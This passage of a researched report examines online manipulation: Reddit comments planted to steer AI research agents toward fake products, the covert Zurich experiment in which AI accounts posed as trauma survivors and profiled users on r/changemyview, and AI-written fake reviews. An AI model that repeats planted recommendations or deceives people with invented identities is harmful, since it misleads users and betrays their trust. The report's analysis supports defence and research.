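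The topic mattered as much as the agent. When the altered page came up, the agents recommended a fake roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports but a fake cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more cautious with unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page never came up, because few user-written pages recurred in those searches. Triedman told 404 Media that a short text is especially likely to influence a language model's answer when its wording closely resembles the question.

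In the main test, the added words sat in the short preview that a search engine shows under each result. This favours the attacker, because a search engine chooses its own preview and may leave the planted comment out. The team therefore also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, using three pages per topic. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the agents still named the fake item in 18% to 31% of all reports. The end of a thread is the worst place for a planted comment because some agents cut long pages short, and upvotes would move the comment towards the top.

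After r/biohackers and similar communities reported real attempts of this kind, the team asked one of the agents 460 questions about supplements. The agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10%.

These results may not carry over to the chatbots most people use. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The team could not attack commercial products without publishing false claims, so they only counted what those products cited when given the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research, so an attacker has much less opportunity to influence OpenAI's research tool. But Ahmed says ordinary ChatGPT, a separate product, has cited some of ReachLLM's posts within a day of their creation.

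Zhang and colleagues also did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation. Ahmed's experience suggests that some don't last, since Reddit has removed several of the posts that ChatGPT cited. Ahmed's answer is to keep publishing, so that new posts replace those that disappear. Replacements cost almost nothing, and a chatbot may already have quoted a post by the time Reddit removes it.

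Karma matters less in this kind of promotion than in the older kind. A comment needs enough votes to be seen by human readers, but to reach an agent that reads whole threads, it mainly needs to stay online, and the account needs only enough karma to be allowed to post. Votes still help, and they are cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) calculates that about 40 cents buys enough upvotes to lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. That figure is based on 20 upvotes at one seller's advertised price of two cents each, and the price list doesn't show how many of those votes Reddit would cancel.

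Moderators can't do much about a well-written recommendation of this sort. As Zhang told 404 Media, real people also post about good restaurants, and a subreddit can't ban such posts just because a chatbot might repeat them. The makers of the agents could have them ignore user-written pages. When the Cornell team tried this with one agent, an automated rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The team warns that such ratings may not reflect what readers lose when first-hand experience disappears from the answers.

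### Reddit's figures

In July 2026 Reddit published figures on its defences. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Reddit blocks 23 million views of spam a day.
- Its automated systems catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.
- It revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day.
- Users saw 20% less spam from January to March 2026 than in an earlier period.

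Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had already given the figures for blocked views and revoked votes in June, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

The first figure is for spam views that Reddit prevented, so Reddit must have estimated how many people would have seen each post had it stayed up. If the first two figures cover the same posts, that estimate averages 920 views per post. Social Media Today misread the figure as 23 million spam views a day that Reddit deals with. It also took the figure to show a significant rise in inauthentic activity, but Reddit attributes the increase in spam it catches to better tools and not to any large increase in spam.

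The number of revoked votes is the most informative figure for judging whether to believe a score. Two million upvotes a day would cost $40,000 at two cents each, but many of the votes Reddit revokes probably came from operators' own accounts and were never for sale. Reddit did not say how many fake votes it misses, or whether it revokes those it catches before real voters follow them.

Reports differ on the period over which spam exposure on Reddit fell by 20%. Engadget compares it with the previous three months, but The Star, which carried Bloomberg's report, and Social Media Today compare it with the same period a year earlier. A 20% fall in three months would be much faster progress than the same fall in a year, though it could also be partly seasonal. Either way, Reddit can only count spam that it eventually recognises. If some promotional comments have become good enough to escape detection,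 measured exposure falls even though users see just as many of them.

### Why Digg closed and Reddit did not

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to *Reddit Launches Human Verification to Combat Bot Crisis*, a blog post about the company's March 2026 announcement. That is probably more than Digg banned in its entire open beta, so the number of fake accounts alone can't explain why Digg closed while Reddit's business kept growing.

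One difference between Reddit and the reopened Digg is the age of their accounts. Reddit has been running since 2005 and has many accounts that existed before language models could write a convincing comment. Most of the people voting on a popular post have a history that the site can compare with a newcomer's. Nearly every account on the reopened Digg was new, so the site couldn't use a short history to tell whether a person was behind an account. An old account is weaker evidence of a real person than it used to be, since operators buy them, but buying one costs more than registering a new one.

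Reddit also has volunteer moderators who know what normal activity looks like in their communities. They made more than 52% of its removals of posts and comments from July to December 2025. Some of those removals were for rudeness or off-topic posts, so the figure doesn't measure how much spam moderators catch. But the r/biohackers moderators noticed a planned sequence of comments that a general filter had let through. Digg had promised a mix of human and AI moderation, but two months is a short time to build up volunteers with that kind of knowledge.

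Reddit also has two decades of past spam to learn from. The notes lyra saw show that Reddit was already combining many signals about each account in 2021, and it now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour across accounts. Digg had to rely on new tools and on vendors whose products had not been trained on data from its users.

Finally, both companies were reporting on themselves. Digg was explaining why it closed, while Reddit was reassuring advertisers, who provided $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown, and AI companies that pay for what it describes as human conversation. Reddit's removal figures are large partly because the site is large, and they could be just as large if half of all fake votes were getting through. To compare Reddit's progress with Digg's failure, outsiders would need to know what share of votes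 and comments is still fake after the removals, which neither company has published.

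## The covert AI experiment on r/changemyview

In March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich told the moderators of r/changemyview that they had been posting AI-written comments there since November 2024 to see how many people they could persuade. They sent the moderators a list of their accounts and a draft of their results. Outsiders can therefore compare what these AI accounts did with the deltas and karma that real users gave them, which is rarely possible because operators seldom reveal their accounts.

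The draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is an extended abstract that the team wrote before the experiment ended. It names no authors, and the researchers have stayed anonymous since. They wanted to test language models outside the laboratory because many earlier studies had relied on paid participants who knew researchers were observing them. On r/changemyview, they could measure success by the deltas that members award.

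### How the team produced its comments

The team compared three conditions:

- In the Generic condition, the models received only the title and text of a post.
- In the Personalization condition, they also received guesses about the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the person who wrote it.
- In the Community Aligned condition, the team used a model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) on old r/changemyview comments that had earned deltas, so that replies would match the community's style and unwritten norms.

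The steps were otherwise the same for every comment:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, screened new posts and rejected those that needed knowledge of events after December 2023, since at least one of the models knew nothing later.
2. A program assigned each remaining post to a condition at random, while keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across conditions.
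3. For Personalization only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their traits.
4. The models wrote 16 draft replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B shared this work in the Generic and Personalization conditions. In Community Aligned, the fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-4o, did it alone.
5. A language model compared the drafts two at a time in a knockout tournament until one remained.
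6. A researcher checked the comment for harmful or unethical content. One of the accounts then posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never more than three hours.

The accounts hardly ever returned to a discussion. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads in the data that moderators later released. The median comment was 226 words long. An account therefore usually had one chance to persuade someone, whereas a human commenter could reply to objections and try again.

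### The reported results

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in the period the extended abstract covers. The team dropped every post that had since disappeared and analysed the remaining 478. The main measure was the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Condition | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular users outperformed | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
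| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The last two columns compare each condition with individual people. Regular users had written at least 30 comments on the subreddit in the year before the experiment, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

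By then the comments had collected over 10,000 karma. The researchers later wrote on Reddit that they had earned "over 20,000 total upvotes and 137 deltas", according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting. At the two cents a vote that one seller advertises, 20,000 upvotes would cost $400, but these accounts got them free from members who liked the comments.

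Guessing people's traits made little or no measurable difference. Personalization beat Generic by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way if the groups were about equal in size. Personalization could therefore have helped or hurt by several points.

Training a model on successful human comments, however, seems to have made it less persuasive. This may be because the fine-tuned model learned to write like the people it outperformed least. Another possible explanation is that the drafts came from one model instead of three, so the judge had less variety to choose from. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that told members about the experiment, the moderators made the related argument that using several models for different parts of the work made the findings less sound.

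### The posts that disappeared

The team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. Ordinary deletion could explain many of these, since people often delete what they post on Reddit. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users deleted roughly half of all submissions to three popular advice subreddits, mostly within the first day or week. An opinion about teachers' pay is less sensitive than a question about one's marriage, so we might expect fewer deletions on r/changemyview. But the subreddit requires posters to reply within three hours, and moderators may have removed some posts for breaking this or another rule.

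The larger problem is that these posts disappeared after the AI comments went up. If people who enjoyed the discussion were more likely both to award a delta and to leave their post online, excluding the missing posts inflates the success rate. Excluding them could also lower the rate, since someone who has just lost an argument may want to delete their post.

If the three groups were equal in size, the overall rate was about 14.6%, or about 70 deltas on 478 posts. If none of the dropped posts had earned a delta, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%. That is still about two and a half times the human baseline, but the reported figures put the average at more than five times the baseline.

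Even that comparison may be too harsh. The extended abstract doesn't say whether the human baseline also leaves out deleted posts. If it does, the original comparison treated both groups alike, and adding the deleted posts back only for the AI accounts would be wrong.

The totals for the whole experiment allow a partial check. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. This doesn't contradict the 17% and 18% in the headlines, because the 1,783 comments include those on posts that later disappeared. At 70 deltas per 1,061 comments, 1,783 comments would earn about 118 deltas. The other 19 could have come from the dropped posts, on which the calculation assumed no deltas.

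Follow-up replies can't explain the lower rate, because Jaidka and Ahmed counted almost none. The source of the additional 722 comments is less clear. The extended abstract covers the period up to March, and the team contacted the moderators on 17 March, so later posting explains some of them at most. Others may have been early tests, or comments by accounts that Reddit had already hidden from other users. Users can't award deltas to comments they can't see, so hidden comments would make the 7.7% an underestimate.

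The 14.6% rate estimates how often a comment succeeds when the post stays up. The 7.7% rate is a better guide to an operator's success rate per comment, because an operator can't know in advance which posts will be deleted. The Community Aligned condition, at 9.0%, did better than 75% of experts, so accounts with a rate of 7.7% would rank somewhat lower, provided that the human rates include deleted posts. That is a good result for a new account, but it doesn't support the team's claim of "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

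### Sixteen drafts against one

Each AI comment was chosen over 15 other drafts, while the human baseline includes every top-level comment, even those written quickly. The experiment therefore can't show that a model argues better than a person who makes the same effort.

This is still a realistic comparison for a site that has to defend its scores, though, because extra drafts cost an operator so little. At the earlier example's assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 16 drafts of 300 tokens cost just under five cents. Drafts for all 1,783 comments would cost about $86, plus a few cents per comment for the tournament. Most of the effort is in checking the comments by hand, which would take about 30 hours at a minute each, but an operator who doesn't care what the accounts say can skip it.

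Some other features of the comparison favoured the human commenters. The baseline counted a person's comment as earning a delta if anybody earned one in the replies beneath it. People can also choose posts on subjects they know well, while the AI accounts answered posts that a program had selected. The team checked whether the AI accounts did better only because they commented early, and reported that the results held after it controlled for timing.

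The AI accounts had advantages too. They could claim any experience that suited the argument, which an honest person can't do. They also didn't have to answer posts about recent events, which the screening removed. The extended abstract doesn't say whether the baseline excludes such posts. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that the comparison also depends on none of the supposedly human commenters having used AI. If some did, and it helped them, the true human rate is lower than 2.7%.

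Later experiments provide a much better comparison with people who are trying hard to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. They could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. Coaching the experts, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not remove the gap.

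The coached experts matched the AI when the researchers made it reply at human speed and with messages of human length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. This may also explain part of the result on r/changemyview, where the accounts could repeatedly post a 226-word argument within minutes. However, the 2026 experiments used live conversations, while the Zurich accounts usually posted once. There is now stronger evidence than the Zurich experiment that AI can out-persuade most people. The Zurich team added the finding that ordinary members of a community will reward such comments with the community's own reputation score.

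### What a delta says about belief

A delta records what someone was willing to say in public soon after reading a comment. It doesn't require them to give up their original opinion. In a thread the team reproduces in shortened form, someone who had argued for higher pay for teachers in hard-to-staff subjects awarded a delta and thanked a commenter for pointing out factors they had ignored. The change may be real, but it is small. Some people may award deltas out of politeness, or because the subreddit encourages them to be open-minded.

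The team does not report checking these people's views again later. It cites earlier research in which conversations with a model had lasting effects on people's opinions, but a long conversation may affect people differently from a single comment. We therefore can't tell how many of the 137 deltas reflected a change of view that lasted a month.

A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), suggests the result may not apply to people who haven't asked for counterarguments. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One of these argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without saying it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a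 yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

The accounts in the r/changemyview experiment hid that an AI had written their comments, but readers could see that the comments were meant to persuade, because that is the subreddit's purpose. The results are probably closer to those of Kalla's open conversation. The same accounts might change far fewer minds in a subreddit about cooking or football, even if their comments earned as many upvotes.

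### The people the accounts pretended to be

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label each of the released comments, and found that 657 of them, or 42.9%, claimed some identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. The identities were invented, so all of these claims were false. The model also labeled 46.1% of comments as referring to the other person's identity, and 67.2% had at least one of the two labels.

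The definition behind the 46.1% figure covers references to the other person's characteristics, but one of the published examples got the label for mentioning "teenagers" in general. The figure therefore does not mean that nearly half of the comments used a profile of the poster. The figure for claimed identities seems more reliable, because the researchers reviewed 50 comments with identity labels and 50 without and found no systematic errors.

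Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the accounts with human commenters on the subreddit:

| | AI comments | Human comments in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to authority | In nearly all comments | In fewer than half |
| Most common basis for the claim | Outside sources (74.8%), then personal experience (64.7%) | Personal experience |
| Disagreement and concession | 93.3% disagree, 72.6% concede something | Roughly equal |

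On this evidence, a typical AI comment disagreed, conceded a point, and backed its case with a source and a personal story. The labels record only whether a comment appealed to a source, not whether the source existed or supported the claim.

The human figures come from earlier papers, not from the same threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say a comparison within threads still needs to be done. Some of the contrast could come from the type of comment. The subreddit requires every top-level comment to challenge the post, so a high rate of disagreement is normal in those comments, whereas replies further down may agree. The AI comments were also long, which left more room for a source and a story.

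Many careful human commenters also cite sources and mention their jobs. This pattern might help moderators choose which accounts to check for AI, but the study didn't measure how many real people the pattern would wrongly flag.

It is also impossible to tell from the released comments whether the false identities worked. The archive doesn't show which condition a comment belonged to, and the analysis didn't compare the deltas of comments with and without a claimed identity. The high success rates could come from better arguments or from invented testimony, and probably come from both. This is a serious gap because the two explanations would worry a site for different reasons. Good arguments from an AI account might still help readers, but a false report from a supposed witness gives them false evidence.

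### What members missed and Reddit caught

The researchers reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The extended abstract leaves out what happened to most of the accounts. The team started with 34, and Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them (62%) within the first two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

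Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Its systems therefore probably caught the accounts as ordinary spam. The systems may have used technical details that members can't see, but Reddit hasn't explained how they identified the accounts.

The other 13 accounts were all still active when the moderators listed them in late April, so Reddit seems to have removed none of them in the months after those first two weeks. If this is typical, an account's risk of removal falls sharply after its first few weeks, and an operator can treat the early losses as a starting cost. At a typical price of 50 cents for a phone verification, replacing 21 accounts costs $10.50.

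The members' silence is imperfect evidence that they suspected nothing, because the subreddit's Rule 3 limits what they may say about one another. When the CMV Mod Team announced the experiment, it had to explain that the rule did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts it had listed. A member who suspected a commenter of being a bot therefore had a reason not to say so in a reply. Some might have reported it privately instead, where the researchers couldn't see it. But the moderators, who do see reports, learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them.

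The researchers estimated that the accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day, while everyone else on the subreddit posted about 7,000. The 13 accounts earned 137 deltas in total, an average of between 10 and 11 each, well short of the 30 that the team required to count someone as an expert. No single profile would have looked like that of an unusually successful debater, so only someone who knew the accounts were connected could have noticed how well the operation was doing.

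A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated detection because of the incident (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). In March 2026, Reddit announced checks to confirm that a person is behind an account.

### The dispute over conduct

The moderators announced the experiment to members on 26 April 2025. Their main objections were that the subreddit bans undisclosed AI content and that the team had neither asked permission nor told them about the experiment until it was over. They wrote that they would have refused permission. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said that the subreddit gladly helps researchers who approach it beforehand, but that this study crossed a line because it manipulated members instead of just observing them.

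The invented identities caused the most anger. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and described the abuse in detail. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documented another that wrote "as a Black man" that media companies had made Black Lives Matter go viral, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. People who had lived through such things may have replied believing they were talking to someone who understood.

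The profiling was a separate complaint. If a third of the 1,061 posts fell into the Personalization condition, a model went through the posting histories of about 350 people. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the model's instructions, which were to guess each person's age bracket, ethnicity and politics from clues such as slang, life events and the subreddits they visited. The instructions also falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that the model needn't worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers replied that they had used only broad categories and a two-step process to protect privacy. The Decoder found that this did not fully match the study's preregistration, which included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive.

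The two sides also disagree about what the university approved. The extended abstract says the university's ethics committee approved the study. The moderators say the committee authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the team switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four on reducing polarisation in political debate. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

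The team did not follow the last two pieces of advice. The university says such advice isn't legally binding, so ignoring it may not have broken any formal condition. But calling the study "approved" is misleading, because the committee told the researchers to respect the rules they went on to break. Retraction Watch could not establish whether they had changed their design in response to the committee or for some other reason.

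The researchers had a serious case for secrecy. People who want to manipulate a community don't warn it, and members who know that some comments come from an AI will read all comments differently. The team chose a place where people ask others to argue with them, kept the number of comments low and read each one before posting it. It also disclosed the experiment voluntarily, and the moderators might never have found out otherwise. The researchers told the subreddit's members, in Reddit replies quoted by The Washington Post, that "an unaware setting was necessary" and that the committee had accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical.

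This argument justifies hiding the use of AI much better than it justifies what the comments said. The team could have forbidden the models to invent personal histories, and members would still not have known that they were reading AI text. The results would also have been easier to interpret, since nobody would have had to wonder how much the false testimony contributed. Profiling is no easier to justify, because it intruded on hundreds of people and produced no clear gain in persuasion, although the team could not have known that result in advance.

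The human review doesn't seem to have worked as the researchers described it either. They said none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The rape survivor's story also passed the review. The reviewers may have been looking for insults and dangerous instructions rather than lies about who was speaking.

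Several specialists in research ethics strongly criticised the experiment. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that it was the worst violation in internet research she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether r/changemyview could still do its job if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) said that the accounts had misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated. It also warned that companies might use the scandal as a reason to shut out researchers who follow the rules.

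Others had more mixed views. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, said that deception can be justified when research has high social value, but that researchers should involve the communities they study. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, said he felt violated but thought the researchers meant well and were right about the threat from AI.

Many critics compared the case with Facebook's experiment on emotions, in which the company altered people's feeds to see whether it affected their mood. That experiment involved more than 689,000 users, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, and the Zurich accounts commented on fewer than 2,000 posts. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, still considered the Reddit experiment worse because it felt more personal. The Zurich accounts spoke to particular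 people about their own opinions and lied about who they were.

### How the dispute ended

The moderators complained to the university before they told their members. They asked it to apologise publicly, review how the study was approved, and advise against publication. The ethics commission replied that it had investigated carefully and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny and said it would coordinate with communities before future experiments. It had no legal power to stop publication and did not want to. In its view, the project "yields important insights", the risks were minimal, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

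Two days after the announcement, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that Reddit was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the accounts. The researchers had at first refused the moderators' request not to publish, but within days the university said that they had voluntarily decided not to. By then they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to a message that one of them sent to a colleague and that The Atlantic quotes.

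Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the team later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". It also reports a new account from the university, which said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the project while it ran. The university argued that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This account is hard to reconcile with the university's earlier formal warning to the principal investigator, unless the warning went to someone other than the lead researcher or had little practical force.

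In mid-2025, Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to work out whether the university or the individuals were responsible. The university's internal inquiry and Reddit's demands were still unresolved then. As of December 2026, neither the university nor Reddit seems to have published the outcome of either.

The decision not to publish gave the moderators the deterrent they wanted, because it showed other researchers that they may be unable to publish if they break a community's rules. It also left the team's claims unverified. Copies of the extended abstract still circulate, and people still quote its 18% figure, but the team has not released the data that would show how many of the 583 dropped posts had earned a delta.

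## AI-written reviews and the rules against them

A fake review comes with a star rating, which the site adds directly to the average. It can therefore change the score without persuading anyone, whereas an AI account on r/changemyview earned a delta only if it persuaded someone. The review's text only has to get past the site's filter and sound believable to shoppers, and a language model can write it for a fraction of a cent.

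### How a fake review pays

Suppose a restaurant has 40 genuine reviews averaging 3.6 stars, on a site that rounds averages to the nearest half star and so displays 3.5. The owner then adds 20 false five-star reviews:

(40 × 3.6 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 244 / 60 ≈ 4.07

The display rises to 4 stars, but the owner could have managed with far fewer false reviews. The display changes at an average of 3.75, and five false reviews are enough to reach 3.76. Reaching the next step, 4.5 stars, would take 35. Raising the average of n reviews from m to t takes n(t − m)/(5 − t) five-star reviews, so a restaurant with 400 reviews averaging 3.6 would need 48 to gain the same half star.

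Rounding also protects the owner once the site starts removing fakes. If the site removes 15 of the 20, the displayed rating stays at 4, and it returns to 3.5 only after the sixteenth removal. Rounding can help a rival too, since seven false one-star reviews would lower the original displayed rating from 3.5 to 3.

Economists have used this rounding to measure what half a star is worth. Restaurants averaging 3.74 and 3.76 are about equally good, but the second displays an extra half star, so a difference in their revenue probably comes from the display. Michael Luca used this method on Yelp in 2011 and estimated that one more star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. Georgios Zervas, who studies Yelp at Boston University, described the 9% figure as causal in Fox 13's *Food fight* (2019). Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder applied the same method to San Francisco restaurants in 2012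 and found that an extra half star made them sell out 19 percentage points more often. Both studies provide good causal evidence, but they are more than a decade old and cover only restaurants.

If half a star is worth half of Luca's estimate, a restaurant with sales of $1 million gains $25,000 to $45,000 a year. Assuming a profit of 30 cents on each extra dollar, that is $7,500 to $13,500 in added profit. Twenty accounts at 50 cents each cost $10, and even a broker charging $20 a review would charge only $400 for twenty. The owner's decision therefore depends mainly on two terms in the earlier formula, V, the value of the higher score, and p × L, the loss the owner expects from getting caught, and hardly at all on the cost of accounts and text.

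V may be growing, because chatbots now read reviews too. According to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), the review site Trustpilot commissioned a study of 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as the next review site. The study did not show that being cited raises sales, and Trustpilot has an interest in suggesting that it does.

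### Who buys reviews, and against whom

Businesses fake more reviews when they have more to gain from a better average rating. *Fake It Till You Make It*, by Luca and Zervas, used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's algorithm filtered out as a proxy for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp, cheated less. When competition increased, restaurants became more likely to receive fake negative reviews. Because this method relies on Yelp's filter, it can't count fakes that the filter missed. Luca and Zervas partly addressed this by also analysing businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting reviews.

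*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) looked for fake reviews without relying on a filter, by comparing reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. A hotel's quality is the same on both sites, so it can't explain a gap between them. Hotels near competitors with a strong incentive to cheat, typically independent hotels whose owners had no other hotels, had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. The most likely explanation is that some of those competitors wrote the extra negative reviews.

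Sabotaging a competitor with fake negative reviews may not always work. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) found in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* that manipulated reviews on Apple's App Store improved an app's sales rank within a week, even when they were negative. One possible reason is that more reviews make an app look popular. A restaurant with a visible average rating and competitors on the same street has less reason to expect this benefit.

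The market for these reviews operates fairly openly. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who use Facebook to offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews. Specialised websites organise similar schemes with people or bots. A reviewer who orders the product and later gets the money back has a genuine purchase on record, so a site that only accepts reviews from buyers can still publish false ones. Requiring a purchase does make false reviews more expensive, because somebody has to pay for the product each time, and using a language model to write the review saves the seller very little.

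### Can readers or language models spot the fakes?

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, ran three connected studies of AI-written product reviews. They first analysed real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words and often contained misspellings. They then gave OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1 product information and detailed instructions based on these findings. They told it to use a casual tone, vary the length, make about five mistakes per ten reviews and avoid semicolons.

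The test set had 25 of the real reviews, chosen at random, and 25 generated ones. The team compared the two sets as wholes rather than pairing real and generated reviews of the same product. It found no statistically significant differences on 13 features, such as length, rating and number of errors. But a test with only 25 reviews on each side can miss large differences, and the generated reviews averaged 66 words against 36 for the real ones, so the sets were only roughly alike.

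In the first study, 288 UK adults, from a sample recruited to reflect the population, judged all 50 reviews one at a time. They got 50.8% right, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was 67, well above their accuracy, and neither confidence nor experience with language models predicted accuracy. Younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose a little with practice but levelled off at around 51.5% after 35 reviews.

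The second study gave the same reviews to seven language models, three times each:

| Judge | Real reviews recognised as real | Generated reviews recognised as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 66% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |

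Most of the models labelled nearly every review real. ChatGPT-o1 recognised only one fake in 75 attempts, although it had written the fakes. Meng and colleagues report overall accuracies between 35.6% and 50%, but the lowest figure, for Gemma, doesn't match the rates in the table, which imply about 43%. The test used only 50 reviews, so most of the differences between the models could be due to chance.

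The third study looked for the cues that misled each group:

- People distrusted praise. The higher a review's star rating, the more often they called it fake, whether or not it was.
- The models trusted length. They did better on longer real reviews and worse on longer generated ones.
- Real reviews with more writing errors were easier for the models to recognise as real. People showed a similar but weaker tendency, which could be chance.

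People distrust praise, so they reject genuine five-star reviews as well as fake ones. This makes them look better at detecting five-star fakes than they are. Their distrust of praise also means they readily believe fake negative reviews, which helps anyone attacking a competitor.

Participants in this test had a harder task than a real site does, because they saw isolated reviews, while a site can also see when an account was created and what else it has reviewed. But it helped that they knew to look for AI text, which shoppers usually aren't doing. University of South Florida's *From trust to doubt* (2025) describes research which found that people tend to believe the reviews they read, even when they shouldn't.

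Context doesn't necessarily help shoppers either. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports on research by Ashvin Gandhi, Brett Hollenbeck and Zhijian Li, who showed people whole products rather than single reviews. People repeatedly trusted products with bought reviews and distrusted honest ones. Honest sellers can lose sales because shoppers know others cheat. Osborne concludes that awareness campaigns, which help against many kinds of online fraud, do little here.

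All seven models in the Hidden Persuaders test date from 2024 or early 2025. Since people already couldn't recognise ChatGPT-o1's reviews, better writing models can hardly make them do worse. The results for detection by models are less likely to last, because newer models may be better judges. Meng and colleagues also gave each model only one simple instruction and no training for the task, and they cite a 2022 study in which a model trained to detect fake reviews did well where people struggled.

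The test's definition of a fake review is also a problem, because it counted any review written by an AI as fake. A real customer may use a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint, and a paid reviewer may write lies by hand, so even a perfect AI-text detector would flag the honest complaint and miss the paid review. Meng and colleagues recommend verifying purchases instead of judging text. They note that watermarks, hidden patterns that would mark text as AI-written, don't yet work on anything as short as a review.

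"Online consumer reviews can no longer be trusted", a July 2026 commentary by Susan Mudambi and David Schuff in *Nature Human Behaviour*, makes a milder argument than its title suggests. Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026) explains that Mudambi and Schuff, who have studied reviews for years, want shoppers, businesses and sites to become better at evaluating reviews and don't consider them worthless.

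### What the removal figures show

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to company figures summarised in NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (November 2026). The removals made up 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted in 2025. Automated systems made 91% of them, according to Business Quarter, and more than 200 specialists handled complex cases.

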